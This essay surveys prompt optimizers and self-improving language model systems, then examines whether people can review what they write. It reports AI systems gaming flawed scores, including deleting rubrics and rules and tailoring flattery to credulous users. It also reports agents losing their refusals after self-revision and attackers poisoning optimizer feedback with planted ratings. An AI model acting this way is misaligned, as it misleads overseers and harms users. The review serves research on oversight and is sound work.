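A person wrote Promptbreeder's hyper-mutation prompt, and it never changes. Tao and colleagues object that "the loop is never closed", and that prompt optimization is therefore limited by what a person can write. SePO uses the same procedure to improve both other prompts and its own, which they call "self-referential closure".

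SePO still has fixed parts, including its search program and scoring rule. Even if the system could rewrite the search program, some other fixed part would have to do the rewriting.

The more useful question is whether the fixed part limits the rest. APE's fixed prompt clearly can, because it asks for a variation with the same meaning, which discourages adding new information. Promptbreeder's request to summarize and improve an instruction is much less restrictive. Evolving SePO's prompt agent produced a small gain, which suggests that the top instruction wasn't the main limit.

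### Plateaus and fresh starts

The published runs of APE, OPRO and Promptbreeder all improved more slowly over time or levelled off, so their gains probably did not compound strongly.

An improver may still be getting better when scores plateau. The task prompts may already be close to the best the weights allow, or the scores may be too noisy to show small gains. Testing the same improver on a new, harder task would help distinguish these explanations.

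Yu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why progress might slow. They prove that finding the best prompt within a length limit is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. This also applies to a system that improves its own search, but the proof concerns the worst case, and ordinary tasks may be much easier.

They also show that a system can't keep improving just by adding advice. Once a prompt is far longer than the answer, the model's output depends almost entirely on the prompt. It then gives much the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token. The theorem doesn't give the prompt length at which this affects a real model.

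Promptbreeder also loses any progress in how to rewrite prompts when it moves to a new task. Each mutation prompt belongs to a unit tied to one task, as Tao and colleagues point out, and a new run begins with the original lists.

STOP shows that an improver can carry over. In STOP, an improver is a Python program that takes a solution to a problem, a scoring function and access to a language model, and returns what should be a better solution. The first improver, $I_0$, asks the model for several new solutions and keeps the best one. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can also work on its own code:

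$$I_t=I_{t-1}(\hat u,\,I_{t-1},\,L)$$

Here $L$ is the language model, and $\hat u$ is the average quality of the solutions an improver produces on training tasks. The code includes the prompts sent to the model, so STOP can rewrite them as well as the search procedure. GPT-4 proposed several known search methods, including genetic algorithms.

Zelikman and colleagues started with a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden subset of the bits determines each string's label, and the solver must predict the labels of new strings from examples that include some errors. Average performance on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-revision with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model.

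They then took one of the better GPT-4 improvers, after four rounds, and tried it on five other tasks without further changes:

| Score (%) | Starting solution | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| Satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT) | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
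| Dividing a network in two (maxcut) | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| The bit puzzle without errors | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |

The improved version did better on all five tasks. This is much stronger evidence than Promptbreeder offers that the improver itself got better, because both versions started from the same solutions, on tasks that weren't used in the self-revision. But the researchers picked a successful improver for the test, and all the tasks are algorithmic. The improved program also keeps querying the model until it runs out of calls or stops making progress, so some of its advantage may come from using more of its allowed calls.

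It is weaker evidence of compounding, because three or four rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would continue. Zelikman and colleagues also note that an improver can get better at other tasks without getting better at improving itself.

The results in *Escher-Loop* are more mixed. Liu and colleagues froze the highest-rated optimizer from their system and compared it with a hand-written one on three geometry problems. The frozen optimizer often did better on two, packing circles and arranging spheres around a central sphere, but worse on the third. It did not beat the best score of the full system, in which the optimizers kept changing, on any of the three.

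Liu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from optimizers that keep adapting as the programs change. In other words, the optimizers may have become better suited to the programs they were working on at the time, more than they became better at improving programs in general.

### How far each system gets

Researchers classify these systems by what they are allowed to change. Zelikman and colleagues group APE, OPRO and Promptbreeder as systems that produce better prompts but not better programs for making improvements. That description fits APE and OPRO but understates what Promptbreeder does, because it also evolves the mutation prompts that are part of its search procedure. Tao and colleagues describe it more accurately as "an early form of self-referential prompt evolution".

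All the systems below have produced self-made gains on some tasks. They differ on the other three claims:

| System | Lasting self-change | Better improver | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt, GEPA | Yes, if the same model writes and uses the prompts | No, the rewriting instructions are fixed | No |
| DSPy bootstrapping | Yes, in the compiled program | A better teacher, but the same optimizer | Two rounds reported |
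| Promptbreeder | Yes, within one task | Possible, but not shown | Not shown |
| SePO | Yes, across tasks | Slightly, on tasks related to its training | Not shown |
| STOP | Yes, across tasks | Yes, with GPT-4 | Not shown |
| Escher-Loop | Yes, within one problem | On two problems out of three | Not shown |

Hu's 2026 thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, identifies three possible bottlenecks to sustaining a self-improvement loop. The system needs experience that recurs, so that old lessons apply to new tasks. It also needs to store those lessons in a form it can use and to reliably identify what caused a failure.

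Liu and colleagues add that optimizers need feedback from concrete tasks and must keep changing as those tasks change. None of this requires changing the model's weights, but it does require a steady supply of tasks with trustworthy scores, which people still provide.

The model also has to be good enough to begin with. In STOP, the same procedure that helped GPT-4 made GPT-3.5 and Mixtral do worse, probably because each bad revision became the starting point for the next.

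## Can people still read and check what the optimizer writes?

A prompt optimizer produces text, so people can read it, compare it line by line with the old prompt, and go back to the old prompt if the new one does badly. After fine-tuning, nobody can tell what the model has learned just by looking at the weights. With most prompt optimizers, people also choose the scoring rule and decide when the search stops and whether to use the result.

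Undoing a change to a prompt is easy in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt optimizers on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. When one edit cut the pass rate on a set of test cases from 88.9% to 33.3%, the system went back to the earlier prompt. People can also restore old weights if they have kept a copy, but with a prompt they can delete one bad instruction and keep the rest, which is much harder with weights. Restoring an old version doesn't undo what the model did in the meantime, such as paying a refund.

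Comparing versions of a prompt works best when the edits are small. *PrefPO*, which presents an optimizer that compares the outputs of two prompts and rewrites the worse one, also measured how much other methods changed the original prompts. TextGrad's prompts grew to 14.7 times their original length on average, and their wording overlapped with the original by only about 13%, so a line-by-line comparison would mark almost everything as new. The paper also cites a study in which practitioners left 78% of their prompt changes undocumented.

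### Why some prompts are readable and others aren't

GEPA's prompts usually read like manuals for the task, such as the page of search advice that Agrawal and colleagues obtained for HotPotQA. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) prints the GEPA prompts for its agents, which help explain how some agents learned to succeed without using the channel provided for requesting information. Their prompts contained rules for using visible features of the task to predict the information they needed.

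In Promptbreeder's few-shot runs, the worked answers mattered far more than the task prompts, so nonsensical prompts could survive as easily as sensible ones. The prompts drifted into text such as "The mutant" for arithmetic and "0x641: cmp esi,ebx;", a line of assembly code, for translation.

An optimizer that valued readable prompts would have to include readability in what it maximizes, for instance with

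$$J(p)=s(p)-\lambda\,c(p)$$

where $s(p)$ is the prompt's score, $c(p)$ is a penalty for text that is long or hard to read, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Promptbreeder selects on $s(p)$ alone, which amounts to setting $\lambda=0$. A meaningless prompt that scores 84% then beats a clear one that scores 83%. Fernando and colleagues compare their system to Picbreeder, which evolves images with people in the loop, and note that Promptbreeder works without them.

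GEPA also selects prompts by score rather than readability, so its prompts are probably readable because its optimizer model writes ordinary English by default.

*PrefPO* tested an instruction telling the optimizer model to make minimal changes. With it, prompts grew to 2.2 times their original length instead of 4.7 times. The share of requests that passed in all 20 test runs fell from 82.4% to 75.7%, though with 148 requests that drop could be chance. Sixteen staff at Distyl AI, which developed PrefPO, rated its prompts at 3.5 out of 6 for clarity and ease of maintenance, against 2.6 for TextGrad's. These ratings are weak evidence because the raters worked for the developer and often disagreed.

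A readable prompt also doesn't show how the search arrived at it. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues argue that GEPA's series of edits is a black box because nothing labels what each edit was meant to fix. When they started GEPA from a defective prompt on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. They propose having the model state a labelled hypothesis before the prompt is rewritten.

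### How a faulty score gets into the prompt

Wahi describes three cases in which faulty scoring led to a bad prompt. They differ in how easily a reader would have noticed the problem.

In one case, the optimizer was rewriting the instructions for a model that rated code from 1 to 5. It replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The model's output no longer contained any ratings, so the test program filled in a 3 everywhere. These 3s were closer on average to the reference ratings than the model's own ratings had been, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The program therefore promoted the placeholder prompt. Only a human check caught the problem, which would have been obvious to anyone who opened the file.

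In another case, a data error caused contracts without required tax clauses to be labelled compliant. The model correctly flagged the missing clauses and lost points for it, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Comparing the new prompt with the old one would have shown the deletion, but only someone who knew the rules mattered would have objected.

In the third case, a model that graded another model's explanations for its decisions favored certain keywords. The optimizer added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those words. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model giving them found defects no more accurately than before. This case would have been the hardest to spot, because a reviewer could easily have taken the new instruction for a harmless rule about style.

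These are one engineer's reports from private systems, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases. They are good evidence that such failures happen in real use, but they don't show how often.

*PrefPO* tried to measure how often optimizers game the test, using prompts that asked for text obeying exact rules. TextGrad sometimes changed the rules to leave a safety margin, such as by replacing "at least 50" sentences with "exactly 65". The output still passes the test, but the user gets something narrower than they asked for. A judge model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for this and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimizer had changed, so the difference between the two methods is more informative than either percentage.

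### Do prompts state the exploits they use?

Biddulph and Carroll tested this in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026). They compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring rules. In one task, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for following it. In another, the model criticized its own word puzzles in front of a grader and was rewarded for hiding mistakes.

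In the remaining task, users had mistaken or speculative ideas, and the rule rewarded agreeing with those who had trusted the model's advice in the past. One GEPA prompt described the whole scheme in plain English. It instructed the model to search its memory of the user, then debunk the idea if the user tended to check facts with professionals, or confirm it if the user tended to follow advice without question.

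Most of the GEPA prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit. The written reasoning of the models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned their exploits less consistently, and in the task about trusting users it very rarely mentioned treating the two groups differently. When a language model deleted the descriptions of the exploit from GEPA's prompts, exploitation fell and the legitimate gains generally remained.

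Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks that suit GEPA, because a model can exploit the rule in them without reasoning about it first. In two of the three tasks, reinforcement learning also earned more reward than any prompt did, so some of what the model learned may be hard to put into words. A prompt only has to describe behaviour that the model wouldn't show otherwise. In an early version of the word puzzle, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimization, so the prompt didn't need to tell it to.

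In a few cases, deleting the obvious lines left phrases that still encouraged the exploit indirectly, though less than the full prompt had. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader could probably find such phrases, but they used a model to edit the prompts and did not test human readers.

### Tampered feedback

Someone could also corrupt the score on purpose. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested this with TextGrad, using GPT-4.1 both to write the prompts and to answer. The optimizer's instructions were always to make the answers more helpful. After each of 50 steps, the researchers counted how many of 300 harmful requests the model carried out, and they reported the worst step:

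| Conditions during optimization | Harmful requests carried out at the start (%) | At the worst step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, scored for helpfulness | 7 | 5 |
| Harmful questions, scored for correctness | 8 | 27 |
| Scores secretly replaced by a measure of harm | 7 | 54 |
| Fake ratings hidden in the questions | 7 | 30 |
| Fake ratings, with real scores for correctness | 8 | 56 |
| Fake ratings, but only a tenth of the questions harmful | 8 | 18 |
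| Fake ratings, with the limits of each question marked | 7 | 15 |

Harmful questions alone did no damage. The optimizer model responded by adding safety instructions without being asked. Tampering with the feedback was much more effective, and it worked about as well on a different optimizer called Trace. The attacker didn't need access to the scoring system, because ratings planted in the questions were enough to mislead the optimizer model. Marking where each question began and ended removed most of the effect.

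The correctness row is worrying for a different reason, since nobody had tampered with those scores. Unlike the correctness score, the helpfulness score seems to have partly rewarded safe answers. A developer could choose the correctness score without thinking about safety.

Reporting the worst of 50 steps overstates the danger of a typical final prompt, though it makes sense if the search could stop at any point. The worst prompts were easy to recognize. One told the model to help "regardless of legal, ethical, or safety considerations". A person who read it would almost certainly reject it, but a company that looked only at the scores might not notice, since the average helpfulness score fell only from 0.61 to 0.57 with fake ratings.

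### Agents that revise their own notes

Problems can arise without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that change through their own experience. They tested stored notes and workflows rather than prompt optimizers, but notes placed in a model's context influence it in much the same way as a prompt.

One agent, built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and wrote down strategies that had worked. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% before this to 54.4% with the strategies in its context, though its weights had not changed. Shao and colleagues did not test unrelated text of the same length, so some of the drop may come from having a long context about programming, regardless of what the strategies said.

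In another experiment, an optimizer called AFlow redesigned the series of model calls that an agent used for programming. The new workflow made three attempts at each task and had a model combine them into one answer. It looked harmless, yet refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the last step tended to pick the most detailed answer, even if it was the most dangerous. Simple probability could produce a drop of this size. If each attempt were refused independently and any answer beat a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did:

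$$0.363^3\approx 0.048$$

or about 5% of the time. Three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so this is only a rough explanation. It does show how a reviewer could read every line of a workflow and find nothing wrong, because the danger comes from how the steps interact with the model.

The change can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed. This example comes from a single run with ten test questions at each check, so it can't show how large the risk is.

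Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models hand-written histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. On average, the models followed the shortcut against someone's interests in 71.8% of cases, and still did so in 51.4% when told to treat the history as reference. None did so without the history, so deleting it would have eliminated the problem. Changes to a model's weights were harder to undo. After self-training had made one model less safe, extra safety training raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

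### Can review keep up?

People who consider prompt rewriting relatively safe argue that frozen weights limit what it can change, and that people can inspect the changes. The experiments by Biddulph and Carroll support the second claim, as do the blatant prompts that Zhao and colleagues found. An optimizer such as GEPA also returns one finished prompt per run, which a person can read in a few minutes before anyone uses it.

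*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares the gaming of scores through weights, through prompts and through selecting among outputs. It separates what a method could express in principle from what a particular optimizer finds. Changing the weights allows more kinds of behaviour than changing the prompt, but a prompt optimizer can still do harm if prompts can produce a harmful shortcut and the optimizer can easily find it. GPT-4.1 could already carry out harmful requests, and the prompt only had to make it more willing. The paper offers a framework and a worked example with invented numbers, so it doesn't show which method is worse in practice.

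The opposing view is that working agents can make edits faster than people can review them. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and adds one note after each. At two minutes per note, reading them all would take more than 33 hours a day. Checking a sample would save time but could miss an important note, since one refund with a high rating was enough to change the customer-service agent. Both views can be right about different systems, because the difficulty of review depends largely on whether changes need approval before they take effect.

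Software can do some of the checking. In Wahi's later system, fixed rules limit the size of each edit, reject instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output format still works. A language model also reviews the edit, but it can't overrule a failed check. Each test set also includes a case that can't be passed without cheating, so a perfect score suggests cheating. Wahi added this case after agents scored 100% by finding stored answers. Without access to files, they scored 68.1%.

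Wahi counts 13 changes that were rejected or reversed over about fifty rounds of editing, and describes each as a bad promotion "that did not happen". But the count includes the empty scoring guide, which the early prototype did promote. Six of the 13 were reversed after the pass rate fell, so catching them depended on the score being right.
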